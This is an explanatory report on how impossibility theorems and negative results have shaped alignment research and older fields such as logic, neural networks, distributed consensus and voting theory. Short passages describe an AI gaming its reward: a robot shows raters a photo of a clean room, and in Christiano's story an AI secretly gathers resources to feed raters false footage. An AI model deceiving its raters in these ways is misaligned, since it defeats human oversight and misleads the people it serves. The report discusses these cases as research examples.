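# How negative results and impossibility theorems changed AI alignment research

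## What a negative result can and cannot say about a research agenda

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims people intend. Researchers have several times proved, or argued from a worked example, that a method they hoped to use cannot work as stated. These negative results concern machines that must trust their own successors, agents that must accept being switched off, AI systems that argue against each other before a judge, and whether alignment can be guaranteed at all. In response, some researchers dropped the method, some restated the goal, and some carried on much as before. Comparing these cases requires a few basic terms from machine learning, an account of what an impossibility proof establishes, and a way to judge whether the proof caused anyone to change course.

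### Policies, rewards and human feedback

An agent is any system that chooses actions, and its policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation. A reward function assigns a number to the agent's behaviour, and training adjusts the policy to raise that number. A utility function also assigns numbers to outcomes, but theorists mostly use it to describe what an agent or a person prefers, whether or not training is involved. Because actions have uncertain results, agents in both settings usually maximise expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible results, each multiplied by its probability.

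For many aims, nobody can write down a reward function. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people instead compare pairs of outputs and mark the better one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and then train the AI to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

Suppose raters judge a cleaning robot from camera footage. If it tidies the room, they award 10 points with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, for an expected reward of 9. If it holds a photograph of a spotless room in front of the camera, they award 12 points with probability 0.8 and nothing if they notice, for an expected reward of 9.6. Training for expected reward favours the photograph, although that plan has zero utility for the owner whether or not the raters notice.

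### Theorems

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no object can meet all of a stated list of conditions at once. Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) describes it as showing that a problem cannot be solved "as described in the claim", and the qualification matters. Nancy Lynch's *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* (1989) includes a small example. In 1976 Armin Cremers and Tom Hibbard were studying two programs that share one resource, such as a printer. Only one program may use it at a time, each must get a fair turn, and they communicate through a single memory cell. Cremers and Hibbard asked how many different values the cell must be able to hold.

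Cremers and Hibbard proved that two values are not enough for a fair scheme. With only two, there will be a pair of situations in which the cell's value and the first program's state are the same, but the second program is using the printer in one and idle in the other. The first program has to wait in one situation and go ahead in the other, but it cannot tell them apart. Two values are enough if fairness is given up, and a fair scheme exists if a third value is allowed. The proof establishes that the conditions conflict but gives no reason to drop one rather than another.

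In *No-Go Theorems* (2021), the philosopher of science Radin Dardashti makes the same point about physics. Dardashti describes a no-go theorem as a contradiction between a goal and a combination of physical assumptions, the mathematics that expresses them, and the theoretical framework around both. Readers tend to reject the goal, because it is the only one of these that nobody has established yet, and they seldom question the mathematics.

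His main example is a theorem from 1967, when physicists wanted to combine two kinds of symmetry. One is the symmetry of space and time, under which the laws of physics are the same in every place and at every steady velocity. The other exchanges one kind of particle for another, such as a proton for a neutron. If the two kinds are independent, the proton and the neutron must have exactly the same mass. Their masses differ, and a joint symmetry looked like a way to explain why. Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved, from five listed conditions, that only the independent combination is possible, and most work on the idea stopped. But between 1971 and 1974, three groups with other aims built theories that join the two kinds, which physicists now call supersymmetric. Coleman and Mandula had assumed that a Lie algebra, the standard structure for continuous symmetries, would represent the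 combined symmetry. The three groups used a more general structure without quite realising it.

Dardashti concludes that a no-go theorem is at first a guide to which assumption one might change, and a poor reason to abandon a programme. This seems logically right, but the historical evidence for it comes from cases in which somebody did find a way around the theorem. The conclusion also assumes that one of the theorem's conditions can be given up. Someone who needs a fair printer queue, for example, gains little from learning that an unfair one is easy to build.

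### Counterexamples and failed experiments

A counterexample describes a case where a proposed method gives the wrong result. It needs no general proof, and people often repair the claim it refutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) retells an example the philosopher made famous. Euler conjectured that in any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus edges plus faces equals two. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A cube with a smaller cubic hole sealed inside it has twice as many of each, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. One character in Lakatos's dialogue wants to scrap the conjecture at once. The teacher declines because the attempted proof still contains something of value, and a more careful statement can exclude hollow solids.

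Paul Christiano is the best-known user of counterexamples in alignment. His *My research methodology* (2021) describes alternating between inventing a training method and inventing a plausible story in which it fails. One such story is enough for him to rule the method out. His story about human feedback is a larger-scale version of the robot with the photograph. An AI predicts the video that each of its plans would produce, people rate the videos, and the AI searches for plans that rate well. If the AI understands the world better than the raters do, it may find a plan that gathers resources in ways they cannot see and uses them to feed the cameras false footage that the raters like. Christiano did not know whether this would happen in practice, but thought it "pretty likely eventually".

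Unlike a checked proof, a story of this sort can contain a contradiction, as Christiano found with one of his own. He had considered a method that searches for models of the world that people can understand, and had imagined it failing because an AI might predict everything by simulating atoms. But no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that includes that same computer. He then found a milder version of the story that revived the objection, in which the AI merely uses concepts alien to people. Critics reply that real networks learn nothing as tidy as the models in these stories. Christiano answers that a method which fails on simple kinds of reasoning will probably fail on complicated ones too. That is a reasonable bet, but a reader who rejects it can accept every one of his stories and still keep using the method.

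A failed experiment leaves even more room for choice. A prediction follows from a theory together with many side assumptions, and when it fails, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, logic does not settle which of them to revise. For example, if the earth moves round the sun, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones over the year. Astronomers saw no shift for nearly three centuries after Copernicus, but the theory was sound. Their instruments were too weak to detect the shift, which was finally measured in 1838. In machine learning, the side assumptions include the data, the size of the network, the training settings and the measure of success. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, lists a Google DeepMind report of negative results for sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a network's internal activity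 into readable parts. The team gave such work a lower priority afterwards, but its tests could not rule out that a better version of the tool would have passed.

The three kinds of result can also overlap. Trials with human debaters revealed obfuscated arguments, which are long false arguments whose flaw neither side in a debate can locate. These arguments then served as a counterexample to a training method.

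### What a result can do to a line of work

A problem is usually stated loosely at first. A formulation is one exact mathematical statement of it, and a problem may have many. The shutdown problem, for instance, is to design an agent that shuts down when told to, does not try to influence whether it is told to, and is otherwise competent. Each of these requirements can be made precise in several ways.

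How a requirement is interpreted can change what is provably possible. Lynch and her colleagues extended the printer puzzle to *n* programs. If fairness means that no program may overtake a waiting one more than a fixed number of times, the memory cell needs at least *n* + 1 values, so 101 for a hundred programs. About *n*/2 values are enough if fairness means only that no program waits forever. They had expected to prove that so few could not work, but their plausible proofs kept failing, and they learned from the reasons for the failures what a working algorithm would have to look like.

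A research agenda is broader than any single formulation. The *Methodology* page of Arb Research's survey sorts the field into about 70 agendas and describes the boundaries as rough, since an agenda may be united by similar methods, similar aims, or a circle of leaders and collaborators. Here, an agenda means a goal together with a favoured family of methods and the people working on them. A theorem can refute a formulation outright, but it affects the agenda only through what those people decide to do.

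A negative result can have four outcomes for a line of work. The work is closed when people permanently stop pursuing its goal by the same methods. It is narrowed when they give up one formulation and continue with another, as geometers did with Euler's formula. It is redirected when they keep the goal, or something near it, but change methods. Lynch mentions computer scientists who turned to algorithms that make random choices after others had proved that algorithms without random choices need a large minimum amount of resources. The work is unaffected when people go on as before. Lynch thought this was the usual response among engineers, whose goals are somewhat flexible. If a system cannot always work, one that works with high enough probability may be enough for them.

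These labels record what people did, which can differ from what the proof justified. In 1932 John von Neumann claimed to have proved that no "hidden variables", unobserved facts fixing the result of each measurement, could complete quantum mechanics. Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that he had assumed something equivalent to his conclusion. Yet the line of work looked closed to most physicists for thirty years, and Dardashti recounts that two physicists still thought von Neumann's answer "rather decisive" in 1963. John Bell's 1966 paper finally made it widely known that the proof did not support that answer.

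### Judging whether the result was the cause

Researchers may change direction after a theorem for reasons unrelated to it. Political scientists have the same difficulty identifying the cause of a single event, and Collier, in *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011), classifies tests by whether they can confirm or eliminate an explanation. Failing a hoop test eliminates an explanation, but passing one does not confirm it. Passing a smoking-gun test confirms an explanation, while failing one only weakens it.

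Timing is a hoop test, so a result cannot have driven researchers out if they left before they knew of it. They may have known of it well before publication. A stated reason is much stronger evidence. If researchers write that a particular theorem made them stop, that is close to a smoking gun, though people tidy up their reasons afterwards, sometimes for funders, and many never write any down.

Where the researchers went also helps show why they left. Researchers stopped by a theorem have every reason to choose work that its conditions do not cover. If they chose work to which the theorem applies equally, or if colleagues with no stake in the theorem moved to the same work that year, they probably had another reason for moving. It also matters whether others continued the original work by dropping a condition. If they did, the theorem did not force anyone to leave, and those who left must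 have had some further reason, perhaps that they cared more about the condition.

No single test can show whether a negative result changed a research agenda. The Coleman-Mandula theorem does not appear to have led to supersymmetry, even though supersymmetry came later and dropped one of the theorem's assumptions. None of the three groups that discovered supersymmetry mentioned the theorem in their first papers, and none had set out to combine spacetime and internal symmetries. The theorem does help explain why other physicists stopped trying to combine them.

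Several rival explanations come up in nearly every alignment case:

- Large language models gave researchers something to experiment on, and a great deal of paid work. Arb Research puts the staff who adjust such models by optimising their output at more than 500 full-time equivalents, against 10 to 50 for many other agendas.
- Agendas depend on a few people, who move. The same survey records that OpenAI has no named successor to Superalignment, its former team for controlling systems more capable than humans.
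- Money draws people towards what funders ask for. The survey lists a call from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy that offered $40 million across 21 research areas.
- Urgency shortens plans. Where the survey could find dates from the heads of large AI companies for fully automating AI research, they ran from mid-2027 to 2035, and a ten-year programme of theory looks poor against the nearer ones whatever anyone has proved.

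John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) adds a less flattering explanation, that selection favours people who work on easy things whether or not those are the right things, though he allows that they might be. This is hard to distinguish from the effect of a theorem, because it predicts a drift away from difficult theory with or without one. The explanations are also compatible, since a theorem may make someone less committed to an agenda before a job offer leads them to leave it.

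These tests can be applied to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment since about 2003, whose change of direction a reader might easily attribute to a theorem. By its own chronology, MIRI concentrated from 2013 on Agent Foundations, a highly mathematical agenda, and from 2017 to 2020 on newer directions that involved more engineering. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) says it pulled back from the newer work because there had been less concrete progress than expected, and MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reports that senior staff had grown more pessimistic about an approach meant to avoid the usual foundations of machine learning. Neither statement names an impossibility result. Lack of money is also an unlikely cause, since MIRI (2020) described its funding as good and ran no fundraiser that winter. The staff said they were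 regrouping and looking for plans that might still work, so they had not left for a rival method that had outperformed theirs. By its year-end update, MIRI (2024) was recruiting communications specialists and researchers in technical governance.

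## Logic, neural networks and distributed computing after their impossibility theorems, 1931 to 1996

Most negative results in alignment are less than fifteen years old, and many of the researchers they affected are still deciding how to respond. Some older fields have had longer to do so. Logicians, number theorists, builders of neural networks and designers of distributed computer systems all faced proofs that something they wanted was impossible, and their fields then developed quite differently from one another.

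### Hilbert's programme

Early in the twentieth century, paradoxes in set theory led some mathematicians to distrust reasoning about infinite collections. David Hilbert wanted to keep that reasoning and prove it safe. His programme, as Richard Zach describes it in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, rested on the axiomatic method and finitary proof theory. Mathematicians would first write their subject as a formal system, with axioms and rules explicit enough that anyone could check a proof mechanically. They would then prove that the system could not derive a contradiction such as 0 = 1, using only simple reasoning about finite strings of symbols, which even a sceptic about infinity accepts. Hilbert gave the plan this form in 1921, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, Paul Bernays, Wilhelm Ackermann, John von Neumann and Jacques Herbrand advanced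 it during the 1920s.

Kurt Gödel was also trying to contribute, by looking for a consistency proof for analysis, the theory of the real numbers, when he found his two incompleteness theorems, published in 1931. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2013) states them for any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic. The first theorem is that the system's language contains statements the system can neither prove nor disprove. The second is that the system cannot prove its own consistency.

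To prove this, Gödel coded formulas as numbers, which turns facts about proofs into facts of arithmetic. He could then build a sentence G that is true exactly when the system, T, has no proof of G. Suppose T proved G. Checking a proof is only arithmetic, so T could also prove that a proof of G exists, which amounts to proving that G is false. T would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is true. The second theorem comes from carrying out the same argument inside T, as Detlefsen (1998) explains in *Gödel's theorems*. T then proves "if T is consistent, then G". If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove G and therefore be inconsistent.

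Hilbert had never wanted T to prove its own consistency, since an inconsistent system proves everything, including that it is consistent. The second theorem harms his programme indirectly. Finitary reasoning was meant to be a modest part of arithmetic, and if the whole of arithmetic cannot prove arithmetic consistent, neither can a part. This step assumes that T can reproduce every finitary argument, which Gödel declined to assume in 1931 but most logicians now accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Kurt Gödel* notes that a few people still question whether the theorem defeats the programme.

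In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that the Peano axioms, the standard axioms for whole-number arithmetic, are consistent. His proof used ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, and much later ω² and ω^ω. The limit of the sequence ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), and so on is an ordinal called ε₀. Gentzen assigned each derivation an ordinal below ε₀ and showed how to turn any derivation of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. A single contradiction would therefore produce an endless decreasing sequence of ordinals below ε₀. Gentzen ruled this out with the principle that every such sequence ends, which cannot be proved from the Peano axioms.

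A small case with a pair of whole numbers, such as 2 and 5, makes the principle plausible. Each move either lowers the second number or lowers the first and replaces the second with any number, even a million. Nobody can say in advance how many moves there will be, but they must eventually end. The ordinals below ε₀ allow far more complicated resets, so how much Gentzen proved depends on how obvious one finds the general principle, as the *Universal Proof Theory, TACL 2022 Lecture Notes* (2023) point out. Apart from that principle, his methods were weaker than Peano arithmetic, so he had not simply assumed a stronger system to justify a weaker one.

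Logicians then asked how much they must assume to justify each particular part of mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these efforts relativised Hilbert programmes, and Zach regards the school that grew up around Gentzen and Kurt Schütte as a direct continuation of Hilbert's original programme. According to the lecture notes, Gödel ended that programme only "in its strict sense", and proof theory is "one of the most successful programs based on a wrong idea".

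In this report's terms, Gödel's theorem narrowed the agenda. Its influence is unusually clear, because Gentzen's proof goes beyond arithmetic only where the theorem required it to. The narrower goal served Hilbert's purpose less well, because he wanted to answer people who distrusted the infinite, and they need not accept a principle about ε₀. In 1955 Martin Löb generalised Gödel's second theorem, and alignment researchers later encountered his result when they considered machines that reason about their own successors.

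### Hilbert's tenth problem

A Diophantine equation is a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, to be solved in whole numbers. The equation x² − 2y² = 1 has infinitely many solutions, while 2x + 4y = 7 has none, because its left side is always even. In 1900 Hilbert asked for a single procedure that would determine whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution. Trying numbers one after another will eventually find a solution if one exists, but it can never establish that there is none.

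In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has an integer solution. The proof uses listable sets, which are sets of numbers that a program can print one by one in some order. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can tell which programs eventually halt. But the halting programs form a listable set, because a program can number all programs, run them side by side, and print each one's number when it halts. So membership in a listable set can be undecidable.

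The remaining task was to translate listable sets into equations. In 1961 Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson showed that every listable set has a corresponding equation, containing a number *a*, and that the equation has a solution exactly when *a* belongs to the set. However, their equations allowed unknowns as exponents, which Diophantine equations do not. Matiyasevich eliminated these exponents by finding a polynomial equation whose solutions grow as fast as powers do. The solutions of x² − 2y² = 1 illustrate this kind of growth. They begin (3, 2), (17, 12), (99, 70), and the numbers in each pair are about six times those in the pair before. An algorithm that could decide whether each Diophantine equation has a solution would therefore also determine which programs halt, and no algorithm can do that.

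Quanta Magazine (2025) describes the proof as shattering a dream of a complete method for at least this corner of mathematics. It ended the search for the procedure Hilbert had asked for, one that handles every equation. Physicists used supersymmetry to get around an impossibility theorem by changing one of its conditions, but nobody has found a similar way around this proof. Mathematicians have agreed since the 1930s on what a procedure is, and nobody has a broader definition to replace it. The only condition left to drop is "every", and a method for most equations would not answer Hilbert's question.

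The negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem may also have ended little research. Davis, Putnam and Robinson were already working towards such an answer in 1961, so the specialists did not have to give up a method they believed in. Afterwards they investigated how far the impossibility extends. Equations in one unknown are easy to decide. Zhi-Wei Sun had proved that the problem is undecidable for equations in eleven unknowns, and lowered the figure to ten in *Ten unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the integers* (2026). The smallest number of unknowns for which the problem is undecidable is therefore between two and ten.

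Others changed the kind of number allowed in a solution. Peter Koymans and Carlo Pagano, in *Hilbert's tenth problem via additive combinatorics* (2024), proved the problem undecidable in every infinite number system generated from finitely many elements by adding, subtracting and multiplying. A second team proved this for an important family of these systems, the integers of number fields, in *Rank stability in quadratic extensions and Hilbert's tenth problem* (2025). Fractions need infinitely many denominators, so neither proof covers them. In July 2026 *Q∖Z is diophantine over Q with 7 unknowns* (2026) still listed the case of fractions as open. By October OpenAI had proved that case undecidable too, with an AI-generated proof. Sun (2026), in *48 unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals*, showed that 48 unknowns are enough for undecidability. Kozachinskiy, Pasten and Vidaux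 (2026), in *Why should Z be Diophantine in Q?*, trace the core of OpenAI's strategy to earlier work by Thanases Pheidas. The negative theorem thus supported more than fifty years of research, almost all of it seeking further impossibility results.

### Perceptrons

Many histories of AI describe a theorem that stopped neural network research for over a decade. The research concerned the perceptron, a machine proposed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt in 1957 and funded by the US Office of Naval Research. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, recounts its press launch in July 1958, after which the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see and be conscious of its existence. In the demonstration, a simulated perceptron correctly identified whether a square lay on the left or right of its visual field 97 times out of 100.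 Because it classified pictures by how much they overlapped, it could not have distinguished squares from triangles of similar size in random positions.

The part of a perceptron that learns is a threshold unit. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold *t* and 0 otherwise. Rosenblatt claimed that his training rule would find suitable weights after finitely many corrections, which is true whenever such weights exist. Marvin Minsky, a former schoolmate, at first doubted this claim, then began to worry about what such a machine could not do.

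The standard example is exclusive-or, which should output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. With weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, a single unit would have to satisfy four inequalities:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ *t*.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so *w*₁ > *t*.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so *w*₂ > *t*.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*.

Adding the second and third gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *t*, which contradicts the fourth. Training therefore cannot find weights that satisfy all four.

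A second layer removes the difficulty. One unit fires when the sum of the inputs exceeds 0.5, and another fires when the sum exceeds 1.5. A third unit subtracts the second output from the first and fires if the result exceeds 0.5, so it fires when exactly one of the two inputs is active.

Rosenblatt's machine already had a layer of fixed detectors in front of the unit that learned, and a detector connected to both inputs makes exclusive-or easy to compute. The theorems in *Perceptrons*, which Minsky and Seymour Papert published in 1969, therefore concern larger pictures. One generalises exclusive-or to parity, the question of whether the number of active points is odd. To compute parity for a picture of a thousand points, at least one detector must look at all thousand. Minsky and Papert proved similar limits for deciding whether a figure is all in one piece. They had no such theorem about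 networks in which several layers learn, but they judged that extending perceptrons in this way would prove "sterile".

In the usual story, Rosenblatt oversold his machine, the book exposed it, and funders moved their money to symbolic AI, which programs computers with explicit rules and symbols. In a 1988 essay on the website The Daily Papert, *One AI or Many?*, Papert mocked a version of this story by telling it as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial. The artificial sister wants the defence department's research money for herself.

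Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, disputes the story. He argues that people came to read the proofs as the end of neural networks because symbolic AI had by then become established, with its own funding and lines of authority. Specialists could read the proofs in several ways. His thesis contains much of the evidence, including some about the timing. Rosenblatt wrote in 1962 that scientists had been arguing over the perceptron since 1957, and he and his colleagues openly acknowledged its limits. A group at the Stanford Research Institute ended its neural network project, Minos, and then built Shakey, a robot that ran on symbolic AI. Work on Shakey began in 1966, three years before *Perceptrons* came out, so the book's publication cannot have caused the move. The group may well have heard the arguments by then, though, because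 Minsky and Rosenblatt had been quarrelling at conferences for years.

Olazaran's conclusion calls for some caution. He assumes from the outset that the outcome of a controversy decides which theory is technically superior, so that superiority cannot explain the outcome. This rules out in advance the possibility that the proofs simply persuaded people. Some of his witnesses also had a stake in the dispute. Charles Rosen of the Stanford group thought Minsky resented seeing someone win fame in a field Minsky had abandoned, but Minsky had called Rosen's own work a waste of time. The dates do not depend on Olazaran's assumption or his witnesses.

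The proofs also mattered because nobody had a satisfactory way to train the earlier layers of a network. The output of a threshold unit jumps from 0 to 1, so a small change to an early weight usually has no effect on the final answer and doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. Back-propagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised in 1986, replaces the jump with a smooth curve. Calculus then gives the effect of every weight on the error, and a network with two layers can learn exclusive-or from examples.

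The theorem probably helped to justify a decision that funders and researchers were already making for other reasons. Neural network research looked closed for about fifteen years, much as hidden-variable theories did after von Neumann's proof. In the longer run the field narrowed, as researchers gave up networks with a single learning layer but kept nearly everything else. The older story is still common in commentary on AI, as surveyed in Triple Ampersand (2020).

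### Agreement when a computer may crash

The consensus problem is getting several computers to agree on one answer. For example, when a transfer involves databases at two banks, either both must record it or neither may. The problem is easy if nothing fails, and by the early 1980s solutions existed for synchronous networks, in which messages arrive within a known time. According to The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (2008), researchers disputed for five to ten years whether it could also be solved in asynchronous networks, which have no limit on delays.

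Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved, first in a 1982 technical report and then in the journal paper *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus in an asynchronous network if a single process, meaning a program on one of the computers, may crash. Lecture notes from the University of Rochester, *The Impossibility of Asynchronous Consensus*, list three requirements for consensus: every working process decides on a value in finite time, all of them decide on the same value, and at least one working process proposed that value. The 1985 proof required less: that some process eventually decide, that no two decide differently, and that both 0 and 1 be possible outcomes. The result holds even if the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once.

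Their argument follows the state of the whole system. A state is undecided if it can still lead to either answer, depending on the order in which messages arrive, and committed if only one answer remains possible, whether or not any process can determine it yet.

Some starting state must be undecided. Suppose every starting state is committed, some to 0 and some to 1. Changing one process's input at a time can turn any starting state into any other, for example 000 into 001, then 011, then 111. So there must be two states that differ in only one process's input but are committed to opposite answers. If that process crashes before it sends anything, the others cannot distinguish the two states. They therefore reach the same answer in both, which means one of the states was not committed after all.

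The harder step is to show that the system can deliver any waiting message, perhaps after some other events, and still be undecided. Suppose delivering message *m* to process P always commits the system, however late *m* is delivered. Then for some single event *e*, delivering *m* just before *e* commits the system to 0, and delivering *m* just after *e* commits it to 1.

If *e* happens at a process other than P, *e* and *m* do not affect each other, so either order leads to the same state, which cannot be committed to both answers. If *e* also happens at P and P then stops responding, the other processes have to decide without it, because it may have crashed. But P may only be slow. When it resumes, it can take *m* first, or *e* and then *m*. These lead to opposite answers, so in one of the two cases the others have already decided wrongly.

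One can therefore run the processes in turn, give each its oldest message, and keep the system undecided forever. No process crashes in this endless run and every message arrives, yet the protocol never finishes, because it must allow for crashes, which it cannot distinguish from delays.

Engineers learned less from this than theorists did. Fischer and colleagues observed that the asynchronous commit protocols then in use all seemed to have a "window of vulnerability", when one slow machine could hold up everything, and said the theorem confirmed what people in the field already believed. They also wrote that the result did not rule out solving such problems in practice, but that more realistic assumptions about timing or less strict requirements were needed. By 1985 they could cite progress on both.

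Randomisation relaxes the requirement that the protocol always finish. In a protocol that Michael Ben-Or published in 1983, processes exchange their preferred values in rounds, and a process that receives too little support for either value tosses a coin. The coins eventually agree with probability 1, although an endless run remains possible. Three coins all fall the same way one time in four, so the chance that they never match in twenty consecutive rounds is about 0.3 percent.

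Cynthia Dwork, Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer (1988) changed the assumption about timing to partial synchrony, in which messages may be delayed for any length of time at first but arrive within a fixed limit after some unknown moment. Their protocols never let two processes disagree, even during the delays, and they finish once messages arrive within the limit. Partial synchrony suits real networks, which usually deliver messages promptly but occasionally perform very badly.

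Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg (1996) instead gave each process a failure detector, a component that lists the processes it suspects of having crashed. The detector may be wrong and may change its list repeatedly. Consensus is possible if most processes stay up, every crashed process is eventually suspected permanently, and at least one live process is eventually never suspected again. The 1985 theorem therefore implies that nobody can build such a detector in a purely asynchronous network. Real systems build one from time-outs, which brings back an assumption about timing, but only in one component that engineers can study separately.

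The theorem plainly helped to narrow work on consensus. "Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process" named two of the directions that others followed, and Lynch, who co-wrote it, helped to develop partial synchrony. Database designers could also accept the guarantees that were still possible, since a protocol that never gives conflicting answers and very rarely stalls is good enough for a bank.

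### Which cases people remember

Research on neural networks, proof theory and distributed consensus continued after their impossibility theorems, but these cases are a poor guide to how often research survives such a theorem, because the fields that survive are the ones with people left to write about them. Olazaran notes that scientists quickly forget a controversy once it is over, and the winning view then seems self-evident. He studied neural networks because that controversy had reopened, which made it "especially interesting" to a sociologist. If back-propagation had failed, *Perceptrons* might now be an obscure book about an early machine. The same caution applies to Dardashti's example of supersymmetry.

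A method that a few people tried for two years and dropped after a good counterexample leaves hardly any record. Hilbert's tenth problem is an exception because it came from the most famous list of problems in mathematics and the proof that ended it was a major result in its own right. Nobody seems to have counted the abandoned methods, so there is no base rate for judging whether a new impossibility theorem will end the line of research it applies to. Alignment researchers have put many of their abandoned proposals online, often with the objection that ended them, so failures in their field are easier to find than those of the 1960s.

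## Voting and fair prediction, and voting theory in the training of AI, 1951 to 2026

The modern theory of voting began with an impossibility theorem, whereas logic and distributed computing were already established subjects when theirs were proved. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no rule for combining people's rankings into a group ranking can meet five undemanding conditions. His question bears on alignment because RLHF combines many annotators' comparisons of a model's outputs into a single reward model. Fair prediction has had its own impossibility theorems since 2016, and the responses to them make a useful comparison.

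### Arrow's theorem

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give Arrow's conditions in roughly this form:

- The rule must give an answer for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The group's ranking must compare every pair of options and be transitive, so that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
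- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B. This is unanimity, or Pareto optimality.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank A against B, and not on where they put C. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose every preference becomes the group's.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five once there are at least three options.

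Majority preferences can be circular even with only three voters. For example, one voter may rank the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the French mathematician who described it in 1785.

Arrow's theorem covers every voting rule, not just majority rule. The proof is short if we assume that the rule treats all voters alike and all options alike. Independence then means that a two-to-one split must have the same result for any pair of options. If the two voters always win, the rankings above produce the cycle, and if the one voter always wins, they produce the cycle in reverse. The remaining case is that the split always counts as a tie. Suppose two voters rank A, B, C and the third ranks C, A, B. A ties with C, and C ties with B, so A must tie with B,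 although all three voters prefer A to B. Arrow's full proof replaces the assumption of equal treatment with a weaker one, that no voter is a dictator.

### Dropping one condition at a time

In 1948 Duncan Black had already studied a case where the theorem does not apply. The options lie along a line, such as low, middle and high tax rates, and each voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it on either side. With an odd number of voters whose preferences are "single-peaked" in this way, majority rule always gives a ranking without cycles, and the median voter's favourite comes top. Such voters never put the middle one of three options last. In the Condorcet cycle every option is last for somebody, so no arrangement along a line fits those voters. Black's solution drops the first condition and depends on the assumption that people disagree along one line.

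Amartya Sen questioned Arrow's assumption that voters supply only rankings. He showed in 1970 that adding each person's strength of preference is not enough, because one person's ten points may mean no more than another's two. The rule can add up the points only if someone measures welfare on a scale that is common to all voters. Suppose that, on such a scale, the first voter in the cycle gets 10 points from A, 8 from B and 0 from C, the second gets 10 from B, 2 from C and 0 from A, and the third gets 10 from C, 5 from A and 0 from B. The totals are 18 for B, 15 for A and 12 for C, so the rule ranks B first, A second and C third.

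A third way out is to let chance decide. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the options so that no other lottery beats it on average in majority comparisons. For the three voters, it gives each option a probability of one third. This drops the requirement for a ranking, and a town that must build one bridge will still get a site that a majority would exchange for another.

Conitzer and colleagues regard independence as the condition to weaken if the only input is rankings. Most practical voting rules do weaken it, but in different ways, so they can produce different winners, and Arrow's theorem does not determine which rule to use. In an example with 23 voters, 4 rank the options ABC, 4 ACB, 9 BCA, 4 CAB and 2 CBA. The Borda count awards two points for a first place and one for a second, which gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first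 places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which forms a cycle. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest of these majorities, A over B, and puts B first.

### Dishonest votes

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved a related theorem about voting rules that pick one winner without using chance, where at least three options can win. Under any such rule, either one voter dictates the result or some voter can sometimes do better by misreporting a preference. In the Borda count above, one of the nine voters who rank B, C, A could claim to rank B, A, C. C would then lose a point and tie with B, and B would win if ties go to the earlier letter.

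In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that opportunities to gain by lying might do little harm if voters could not find them. They described a voting rule for which finding a successful lie is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Bartholdi and James Orlin soon proved the same for a version of instant runoff. These proofs concern the hardest cases, so finding a successful lie could still be easy in others. By 2012 Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz had proved that, for random rankings and any rule not close to the trivial exceptions, the chance that a random lie succeeds falls only polynomially as the numbers of voters and options increase. Computational hardness therefore looks like a weak general defence.

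A community of computer scientists who study voting grew out of this work and has held a workshop every two years since 2006. Two of its members, Vincent Conitzer and Ariel Procaccia, later helped bring voting theory into alignment research.

### Fair risk scores

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. As *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) recounts, the journalists found that the software produced many more false positives for Black defendants than for white ones, and many fewer false negatives. Its makers replied that its predictions were equally reliable for both groups. Both findings can be true, and mathematicians soon showed that a combination like this was unavoidable.

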